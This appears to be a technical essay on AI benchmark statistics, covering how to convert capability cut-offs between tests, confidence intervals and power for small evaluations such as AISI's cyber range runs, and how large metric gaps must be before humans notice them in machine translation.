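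The S-shape is not well established. A version with straight lines that stop at 0% and 100% fitted slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.0095. With straight lines, the conversion between two tests would also be a straight line, except near the ends. The two versions would give roughly the same conversions in the middle of the range, where there is the most data, but could give very different ones for a cut-off of 5% or 95%.

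Lin and Lin tested a similar method by withholding whole families of benchmarks, fitting S-curves to the rest, and comparing the resulting order of models with the order on the withheld benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.84 for models with more data and 0.80 for a broader group. A simpler straight-line method reached 0.85 and 0.82. These are good results for ranking models, but converting a cut-off requires predicting the actual score, which is harder.

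Their work also shows that the scale depends on which benchmarks go into it. When they listed some benchmarks several times and weighted every entry equally, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking, even though the duplicates added no new measurements. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average shift to 0.63 places.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

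The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive, uses the same equation. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A chart on the index's website plots the expected score on each benchmark against the index, so a reader can convert a cut-off without algebra. The reader finds the index value at which the old benchmark's curve reaches the cut-off, then reads the equivalent score off the new benchmark's curve at that value.

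However, a model's index value can change even if nobody has retested it, because every update fits all the models and benchmarks again. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight, but says it may revisit the two calibration points. In the original study, the central estimate of frontier progress was 0.55 units a year, but leaving out random sets of benchmarks gave estimates from 0.43 to 0.64. A policy with a cut-off of 150, for example, should therefore name the edition of the index it refers to. Tying the cut-off to a named model, such as "as capable as GPT-5", would be safer still, because a shift in the whole scale would move that model's score along with the others.

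A general index is also an imprecise measure of a particular danger. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. It offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, and the cyber index includes many tests that the general one leaves out. A threshold for hacking ability should be converted using the cyber index if the model has enough results.

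### Scales anchored in what tasks demand

A different approach rates the questions themselves, so that the scale does not depend on which models have taken the test. Zhou and his co-authors wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and volume of work. Each runs from 0 to "5 or above", with example questions at every level. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus that five people reached through discussion, with an average correlation of 0.86.

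To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are studying. They plot the model's success rate against the demand level, fit a logistic curve, and define the model's ability level as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability level of 4.3 for natural science, and it answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability level would stay at 4.3. They argue that, for the same reason, a score of 70% on one set of logic benchmarks need not show more ability than 50% on another.

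With 18 abilities, a cut-off no longer converts to a single number, because many different ability profiles could produce 50% on the old test and each could lead to a different score on the new one. The method can still predict how a particular model at the old cut-off would do on the new test. A predictor trained on that model's past results estimates the model's chance of success on each new question, and the average of these chances is its expected score.

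On benchmarks that were new to the predictor, its estimated chances were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for another predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions. The first predictor's error on an individual benchmark could be larger. It was also less accurate at predicting which questions a model would get right on new benchmarks than on familiar ones, especially for reasoning models.

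The study's 15 models go up only to OpenAI's o1, and the strongest of them still answered many level-5 questions correctly. Newer models would probably exceed the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for questions above level 5. Their rubrics also cover only text, so they would be of little help in setting a cut-off for agents that operate a computer.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, describes a simpler version for safety testing. Irregular sorts tasks by difficulty, runs each one several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty level. It picks a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate. Adding more easy tasks to the test would raise the average score but not change the capability level.

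A model's level depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and 8% at level 4. Drawing straight lines between these points puts the model at level 3.9 with a 10% success rate and at level 2.5 with a 50% rate. The lower rate makes sense if an attacker can try again. Irregular then compares the levels with a threat model, which sets out the combinations of skills that an attack would need. A model that is good only at writing deceptive emails could not attack a corporate network by itself, but it might be able to if it also had even basic skill at exploiting weaknesses and moving through the network.

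Under this method, a cut-off such as "level 4 at a 10% success rate" could move from one set of tasks to another without conversion, but only if both sets rate difficulty in the same way. If one team's level 4 is another team's level 3, the ratings themselves would need converting to a common scale.

### One ability or many

Converting a threshold through a single latent ability assumes that two models with the same score on the old test will get about the same score on the new one. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses data that could test this assumption. The data are the answers of 1,348 models from a public leaderboard to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

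Two of the models were almost tied. A variant of the small model Phi-3-mini got 3,253 questions right, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239. Yet on 2,158 questions, one model was right and the other was wrong. Chance alone would produce more disagreements, about 2,800, if all the questions were equally hard and the two models were equally able.

The main problem with assuming a single ability is that each model scores far higher than the other on some tasks. On a task about the order of adjectives, Phi scored 92% and DeepSeek 56%. On a task about geometric shapes, Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%. Each task has 250 questions, so gaps this large are very unlikely to be luck. Suppose a developer wanted to convert a 56% threshold on the whole collection, which both models just reach, to the shapes task. The equivalent threshold would be about 22% based on Phi's score and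 56% based on DeepSeek's.

Luo and his co-authors chose these two models as an illustration, but they also have more general evidence. Their method, the latent space item response model (LSIRM), places models and questions on a map and adds a distance to the usual formula:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall level + question's easiness − distance between them

Two equally strong models can therefore do well on different questions. In a separate group of 100 models, adding the distances improved predictions of withheld answers in all ten trials. The improvement was modest, lowering the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, but the baseline predictions already allowed for each model doing better on certain tasks and on questions with certain correct answers.

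Some apparent differences in ability come from the answer format. In one of the tasks, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for 128. A model called BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. We would expect these results if each model always gave the same answer. A 50% cut-off on this task would pass Hebrew-Gemma, at 51%, and fail BgGPT, at 49%.

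Removing such effects statistically does not necessarily improve the scale. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the answer categories, Phi fell from rank 396 to 814 and DeepSeek rose from 344 to 97. But in a smaller experiment with 17 models, the rank correlation with a ranking based on the full text of the answers fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after a similar adjustment.

These findings are compatible with the good fit of the Epoch model. Its data run from weak models of 2023 to much stronger ones of 2025, and a single number explains most of the variation over such a wide range. A cut-off has to separate models that are close in overall ability, and differences in their particular strengths can easily outweigh that small gap. The leaderboard models are mostly small or old by current standards, so the study does not show how large the effect is among today's strongest models.

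### When a converted cut-off is usable

Conversion is easiest to defend when many models have taken both tests with the same harness and scoring rule, and several of them scored near the old cut-off. The developer can then check the conversion formula against these models' scores on both tests. If models that score 80% on the old test score anywhere from 35% to 75% on the new one, no single cut-off on the new test is equivalent to the old one, even though the formula will produce a number.

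The cut-off should also be on the steep part of both curves because, as Epoch AI points out, scores near 0% or 100% barely separate models. Suppose the new test in the worked example had a difficulty of 3.2. Raising the old test's cut-off from 98% to 99%, a difference that one faulty question could make, would then raise the converted cut-off from 40% to 63%.

A rough conversion is still useful if crossing the cut-off only leads to further evaluation, as in METR's template. The developer can set the cut-off at the low end of the plausible range, 37% instead of 56% in the worked example, and accept some unnecessary evaluations. Concluding that a model is safe because it scores a few points below a converted cut-off is much riskier, since the typical error is ten points.

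Tests of dangerous skills are often the least suited to conversion. Few models have public scores on them, and the newest tests may be so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero. The model of most concern may have special training in biology or hacking, and its scores on general benchmarks would understate its ability in that field.

In those cases, running a few reference models on the new test is better than any formula. The developer takes the models that scored just above and just below the old cut-off and puts the new cut-off between their scores on the new test. If the two models rank in the opposite order there, the developer has to return to the capability threshold in its policy and justify a new cut-off from scratch.

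## How test size and repeated runs limit what a score shows

Even when a cut-off suits its test, a model can wrongly pass or fail by chance. Its score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test, and it varies from run to run because most models generate text partly at random. The size of these effects depends mainly on the number of questions, the number of runs and how closely the questions are related.

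### The standard error of a percentage

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains n of them, chosen at random. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A single answer is then 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

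The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of right answers has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true value of p is unknown, so evaluators use the observed score in its place. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, recommends printing the standard error under every score and reporting the number of questions.

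| Questions | Benchmark of this size | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | AIME, a school mathematics contest | 12.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 33 | none (illustration) | 8.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 43 | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version | 7.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |
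| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 14,042 | MMLU | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For a model scoring near 50%, a three-point difference is about seven standard errors on MMLU but less than half a standard error on FrontierMath Tier 4, where each problem is worth 2.3 points.

### Intervals for small tests and extreme scores

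The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). GPT-4o answered 62 of 108 ProtocolQA questions correctly, which gives an interval of 48% to 67%. The true score could therefore be above or below a 50% threshold, although a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score is above the threshold, would be somewhat less demanding.

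The normal interval works well enough in that example, but not near 0% or 100%. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 108 | 48.1% to 66.7% | 48.0% to 66.3% | 48.0% to 66.3% |
| 42 of 43 | 93.2% to 102.2% | 87.9% to 99.6% | 88.0% to 99.4% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

For a score of 42 out of 43, the normal interval extends above 100%. For 0 out of 20, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. The other two methods allow for a success rate of up to 16%, which could matter a great deal if the task is a step in an attack.

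The Wilson interval contains every possible true score p that satisfies

|score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here comes from p rather than from the observed score, so it doesn't vanish when the model gets everything right or wrong. Solving for the two end points, with z = 1.96, gives

(score + z²/2n ± z × √(score × (1 − score)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval in the table assumes that every true score from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test. After r right and w wrong answers, the true score has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + w, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

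Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true scores drawn evenly from the whole range. The normal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller ones. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every test size. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulation drew true scores from the exact distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, it still generally did no worse than the normal interval and often did better.

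They don't give a minimum number of questions for using the normal interval, because that number depends on the test. There is little reason to look for one, since the alternatives take a line or two of code and agree with the normal interval on large tests.

### Related questions

All three intervals assume that the answers are independent of each other. Many tests violate this assumption by asking several questions about one passage of text, or by translating one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several answers wrong at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests:

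clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different questions within the same group, counted in both orders. If the answers in a group are unrelated, the positive and negative products tend to cancel. If the answers in each group are always all right or all wrong, and the groups are the same size, each group counts as a single question.

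On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

A simpler formula from survey research is useful for planning. If each group has m questions and a share ρ of the variation lies between groups, clustering multiplies the variance by

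design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a small model's score varied between draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of the same school mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, so it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

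With ρ at 0.74, the formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. Most of the discrepancy arose because a draw of 100 templates used up a large part of the pool, which made the 100-template scores unusually stable. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

Clustered standard errors also need a reasonable number of groups. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from just 12 software projects. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two of these projects and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the 95% interval contained the score on all 500 tasks only 53% of the time, and with a single project it never did. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match raised the figure to about 95%. Ten randomly chosen earlier submissions were enough to do this for a typical new submission.

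Results within a project are much less alike than results within a template, with a median ρ of about 0.034. If the 12 projects were equally large, the design effect would still raise the standard error on the full benchmark from 2.2 to about 3.5 points. The true figure would be higher because a few projects supply most of the tasks. This larger standard error applies when a reader treats the 12 projects as a sample of software projects in general.

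### Which questions, and which run

Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variation between questions + average variation between answers to one question) / n

The variance in a model's score on a randomly chosen question has two parts: one from the choice of question and one from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. The choice of question then contributes 1/12 and the randomness in answers contributes 1/6. These add up to 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) when the average accuracy p is 50%.

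Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides by K only the part of the variance that comes from the model's answers differing between runs. On 198 questions, the standard error in this example falls from 3.6 points with one answer per question to 2.9 with two and 2.5 with four. More repeats can never bring it below 2.1. An evaluator who treated four answers per question as 792 independent questions would calculate 1.8 points, which is below that limit.

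For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, evaluators can remove the effect of randomness in its answers by scoring each question with the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero for this purpose, because that can change the score. For example, if the model's chance of being right on a true/false test is spread evenly from one third to 100% across the questions, its true score is 67%, but at zero temperature it scores 75% because it always gives its more probable answer.

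The choice of tasks can add more noise to a score than run-to-run variation does. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven current models on 100 programming tasks written by experts, with five scored runs per task and partial credit for unfinished work. The 95% margins of error were 3.3 to 5.5 points either way for the choice of tasks, but only 0.4 to 1.9 points for run-to-run variation.

Which margin of error matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. If the 100 tasks are a sample of the programming work that people might give a model, the choice of tasks matters most, and more runs will not narrow the margin much. If the tasks are the whole domain of interest, such as a company's complete list of jobs to automate, only run-to-run variation remains.

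The top two models on ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.3% and 63.7%. Based on run-to-run margins, the 3.6-point gap is about 2.9 times its standard error, so Opus 5.5 is very probably better on these 100 tasks. For similar tasks in general, the gap has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.7 points and a p-value of 0.20, so it is unclear whether Opus 5.5 is better on those.

The choice of tasks also adds less variance to the score when a test covers a large part of its domain, even if it doesn't cover all of it. If the domain has 200 tasks and the test contains a random half of them, this variance is half what it would be for 100 tasks drawn from an unlimited supply.

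Estimates of run-to-run variation can be unreliable too. Claude Fable 5.1 has the smallest published margin on ExpertCrowd-SWE, 0.4 points, even though its results on individual tasks varied the most from run to run. That variation should produce a margin of at least 1.5 points on the overall score. The published margin is based on only five overall scores, which probably happened to fall close together.

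### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take different tests of the same kind, or only their overall scores are public, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two models near 50% on 500 questions, this is 3.2 points, so a three-point gap is smaller than its own standard error.

If both models answered the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of these differences. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong then contribute no difference. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, the formula becomes

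standard error of a paired gap = √((d − gap²) / n)

When the models disagree on 20% of the 500 questions, pairing lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. Two models near 50% with independent answers would disagree on half the questions, and pairing would not reduce the error at all. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra testing, only question-by-question results. The gain is smaller when the models have different strengths. Opus 5.5's and Astra's scores on the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks correlate at only 0.42, so pairing reduces the standard error of their gap from about 3.7 to 2.8 points.

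Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought.

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon minus Dreadnought | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500, in 250 groups | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. A three-point rule would again reject the significant gap and accept one that isn't, here the gap on HumanEval.

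Ranking models involves many comparisons, which raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. Nine equally good models form 36 pairs, and at the 5% level nearly two pairs would appear to differ. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from 2024 or earlier and corrected for all 36 comparisons. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, would each have passed the 5% test on its own by the unpaired formula. The reanalysis could not pair the models' answers because only overall scores were public. Pairing might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant.

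### How many questions a three-point gap needs

An evaluator can work out before the test whether it is large enough. Power is the probability that a test will show a statistically significant gap when a true gap of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. The 1.96 comes from the significance level. The 0.84 comes from the power, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

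When two models score near 50% on separate sets of questions, the variance of the per-question score difference, V, is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a three-point gap then requires about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.03², or 4,400 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions and disagree on 20% of them, V is about 0.2 and the number of questions needed falls to about 1,700.

Turning the formula around gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that a test of a given size will usually show to be significant:

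minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V / n)

| Benchmark | Questions | Unpaired, near 50% | Paired, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | 30 points | 18 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 14 points | 9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 9 points | 6 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

The figures for 43 questions are rough because the bell curve fits poorly at that size. Of these four tests, only MMLU could reliably detect a three-point gap. A smaller gap can still be statistically significant by luck. On a large test, even a significant gap may be too small for anyone to notice, as researchers have found with machine translation.

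Miller's own example gives 969 questions for a three-point gap, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. He assumes that answers contain no randomness, as when an evaluator reads off the probabilities of multiple-choice options. If each model gave a single random answer per question, the same formula would give about 3,900. Miller also sets the correlation between the two models' scores at 0.5 but mistakenly uses a variance that corresponds to a correlation of one third. With 0.5, the result would be about 730 instead of 969.

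Collecting several answers to each question can partly make up for a small test. For a test of 198 questions, Miller calculates that raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, though the same error makes both figures slightly too high. Going beyond ten answers helps little, because the variation between questions remains.

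### Ten attempts at one cyberattack

Some of the most important safety tests are very small because each attempt is long and expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, built a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

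AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished the task in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the older version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's success rate had apparently doubled, but the Wilson intervals overlap, at 11% to 60% for the older version and 31% to 83% for the newer one.

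Fisher's exact test suits a comparison this small. Given 9 successes in 20 attempts overall, the test shows that chance would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally good versions about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Fisher's test tends to be too cautious on small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, but an ordinary comparison of the two percentages still gives p ≈ 0.18. The newer version would have needed 9 successes out of 10 to reach significance by Fisher's test. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% would require about 40 attempts per version, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) for each attempt.

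The result is still useful evidence that the newer version is better. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand for each version, the probability of this is about 90%. A government deciding whether to warn companies could reasonably act on that, even though a researcher could not claim to have shown an improvement. The newer version also finished AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that attack before.

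*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes "The Last Ones" as a single long task with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Repeating the attack on its network measures only run-to-run variation. A thousand attempts would give a precise success rate for that network but leave the rate on other networks unknown. Counting completed steps gives more detail than pass or fail (the first Mythos Preview version averaged 22 of 32), but the steps belong to one chain, so they are no substitute for 32 separate tasks.

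AISI's chart of these results shades the area between the worst and best runs, which readers could easily mistake for a confidence interval. Extra runs can only widen this band, whereas they normally narrow a confidence interval. Some older models in the chart have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that, so the width of the band is not comparable along the whole curve, even for a single model.

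AISI accounts for both kinds of noise when it estimates how long a cyber task models can complete. It resamples the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and recalculates the estimate each time. However, only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Resampling perfect results gives only perfect results, so the method cannot show how the model would do on other long tasks. AISI warns that a larger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

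### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Most papers that introduce a benchmark leave readers to estimate the uncertainty in the results themselves. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such papers, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This percentage is approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well across the review questionnaire as a whole. The share may also have risen since 2024.

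An error bar can mislead readers who do not know which kind of noise it covers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* calculates its run-to-run margins to be comparable with those of two other programming benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. It warns that leaderboards showing only these margins understate how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks. On its own leaderboard, Opus 5.5's lead over Astra would look secure if judged by run-to-run margins alone.

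Even a correct standard error for the choice of questions assumes that the test's builder drew them at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the papers they reviewed used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 7.0% for all of them. More than a quarter included questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain. If those questions are easier for models than those the test is supposed to represent, the score will be too high. No standard error includes this bias, and adding more questions from the same source will not correct it.

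## How large a score gap must be before people notice it

A score gap can be many times its standard error and still be too small for any user to notice. To find out which gaps people notice, researchers have to compare the scores with human judgements. They have done this most directly in machine translation, where the question came up long before the current chatbots.

### Matching translation scores to human judgement

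Researchers compare translation systems using automatic scores called metrics. The best known, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of words it shares with a human translation. Many researchers assumed that readers would notice a gain of about two BLEU points. Newer metrics such as COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 are neural networks that estimate a translation's quality. Their scores spread over different ranges, so the two-point assumption doesn't apply to them.

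Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how far apart two systems must be on each metric before people notice. They used a proprietary dataset of human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages, and measured agreement by pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = pairs that the metric and the raters rank in the same order / all pairs

Across all the pairs, BLEU agreed with the raters 70.3% of the time and CometKiwi-22 81.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These averages mix nearly tied pairs with pairs that are far apart, so Kocmi and colleagues sorted the pairs by score gap and calculated the accuracy at each gap size from the 300 pairs with the closest gaps. BLEU's accuracy was 70% at a gap of about 1.3 points and 80% at about 3.5. It never reached 90%, even at six points, while CometKiwi-22 reached 90% at a gap of 0.9.

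The raw results fluctuate from one gap size to the next, so they fitted a smooth curve to each metric:

estimated accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−b × gap))

Here a is the accuracy that the metric approaches as the gap grows, and b controls how quickly it does so. The table shows the gap at which some of the fitted curves reach 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy. The COMET figures are in hundredths of the metric's own unit.

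| Metric | Gap for 70% agreement | Gap for 80% | Gap for 90% | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | 70.3% |
| chrF (overlap of characters) | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | 71.9% |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 78.6% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 81.5% |
| COMET-21-QE | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 76.8% |

A gap of 2.34 on BLEU is about as trustworthy as one of 0.56 on COMET-22 or 0.53 on CometKiwi-22. A threshold of three points would correspond to 84% agreement with human judgments on BLEU and more than 95% on COMET-22. On COMET-21-QE, three points would be about 40 times the gap needed for 90% agreement. Rescaling one metric to match another's range would not solve the problem, because the metrics also differ in reliability. For example, no gap on BLEU, however large, is as trustworthy as a one-point gap on CometKiwi-22.

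The fitted figures look more exact than they are. Kocmi and colleagues chose the curve's shape because it resembled the data and levels off. Their thresholds imply that BLEU's curve starts at about 44% agreement for a gap of zero, where one would expect 50%, and levels off at about 89%. The curve reaches 80% agreement at 2.34 BLEU, more than a point below the gap at which the raw data reached it. A cautious reader should probably use 3.5 BLEU.

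An accuracy of 80% means that in four pairs of systems out of five, the system with the higher metric score also had the higher average human rating, possibly by a tiny margin. It doesn't measure how many people notice a difference. Raters are looking for differences, while a user normally reads one translation and has nothing to compare it with, so many gaps that raters confirm probably go unnoticed in ordinary use.

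### The same gap between different systems

BLEU's thresholds depend heavily on whether the systems being compared are related. When one system was an improved version of the other, a two-point BLEU gain agreed with the raters about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, the same gain agreed about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Two versions of one system tend to produce similar phrasing, so a rise in word overlap is likely to reflect fewer mistakes. Unrelated systems phrase things differently, and BLEU gives a higher score to whichever output happens to match the wording of the human translation. CometKiwi-22's agreement with the raters fell much less for unrelated systems, and Kocmi and colleagues advise against ever using BLEU to compare them.

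Other metrics also overrate some systems relative to others. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) converts metric scores to the human rating scale and calculates how far they are from the human ratings for each system. The errors differ between systems, and repeating the measurement within single systems confirms that the differences are systematic. If a metric overrates one system by a point and underrates another by a point, it can show a two-point gap between systems that people rate equally.

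The thresholds carried over only partly to other data. On 1,414 pairs of systems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, the general trend held, but COMET-22 agreed with raters more often than the thresholds predicted and COMET-21-QE much less often. Agreement had also fallen within the original dataset. BLEU's overall accuracy was 73.9% on pairs from 2019 to 2021 and 61.3% on pairs from 2022 and 2023, while CometKiwi-22's fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. The newer systems may have been closer in quality, but the subject matter and the rating procedure had also changed.

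Almost none of the systems in the study were large language models. Kocmi and colleagues also had too little data to check whether going from 20 to 21 BLEU means the same as going from 60 to 61. A more recent paper, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), compared nine systems whose average human ratings ranged from 78.6 to 90.9 out of 100, or about 12% of the scale. The same systems covered about 10% of the scale on BLEU-like metrics, but only 3% to 6% on metrics that work without a human translation. On those metrics, a difference of 1% of the scale therefore corresponds to about 2% to 4% of the human scale.

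Small gaps are also a problem in text summarisation. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score for summaries, has almost no correlation with human judgement among systems with close scores. Its good overall correlation comes mainly from pairs of systems with scores far apart, where people can usually tell which is better without a metric.

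### What changes when the test grows

Kocmi and colleagues also tested how the number of sentences affects a comparison. They took three pairs of systems from WMT's 2023 round, drew test sets of increasing size, and repeated each draw 50 times. As the test sets grew, the average CometKiwi-22 gap stayed roughly constant, but the p-value kept falling. Individual results varied a lot on tests of fewer than 500 sentences.

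The standard error shrinks as a test grows, so the same gap becomes more statistically significant. Suppose the gap is 0.3 CometKiwi points and the sentence-by-sentence differences have a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented value). The p-value is 0.26 with 500 sentences, 0.025 with 2,000, and below 0.0001 with 8,000. The estimated agreement with raters stays at about 68% because it depends only on the gap. A researcher could make an unconvincing result highly significant by enlarging the test, but readers would be no more likely to notice a difference between the translations.

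The gap stays constant only if the new sentences resemble the old ones, because harder sentences can widen or narrow it. On a small test, a gap of 2.34 BLEU may be due to chance, so the agreement thresholds do not replace a significance test. Kocmi and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with the gap.

### A stricter standard: significant human differences

Some researchers want a score gap to reflect a statistically significant difference in human ratings, not just the same order. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023), in *Beyond Correlation*, found that the common rules of thumb about BLEU gaps do not guarantee this. The rules also failed to carry over between translation directions and subject areas.

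In WMT's 2024 round, raters marked errors in the translations, and a significance test on these ratings showed which pairs of systems clearly differed. A rising curve then gave the probability of a significant human difference at each size of metric gap. The table shows the gaps at which this probability reached 80%, next to the gaps at which the metric's own difference was 80% likely to be significant. COMET-22 gaps are again in hundredths.

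| Translation direction | BLEU gap likely to be significant on the metric | BLEU gap likely to mean a significant human difference | COMET-22, on the metric | COMET-22, human difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 5.4 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| English to Spanish | 0.93 | 11 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 2.1 |

For English to German, a one-point BLEU gap is very probably not due to chance, but the gap must exceed five points before a significant difference in human ratings becomes likely. The threshold for Spanish is twice as high. It is also the least certain, because the share of correct predictions ranged from 0% to 100% in checks that left out one system at a time. COMET-22's thresholds for a likely difference in human ratings are far more consistent across the three directions.

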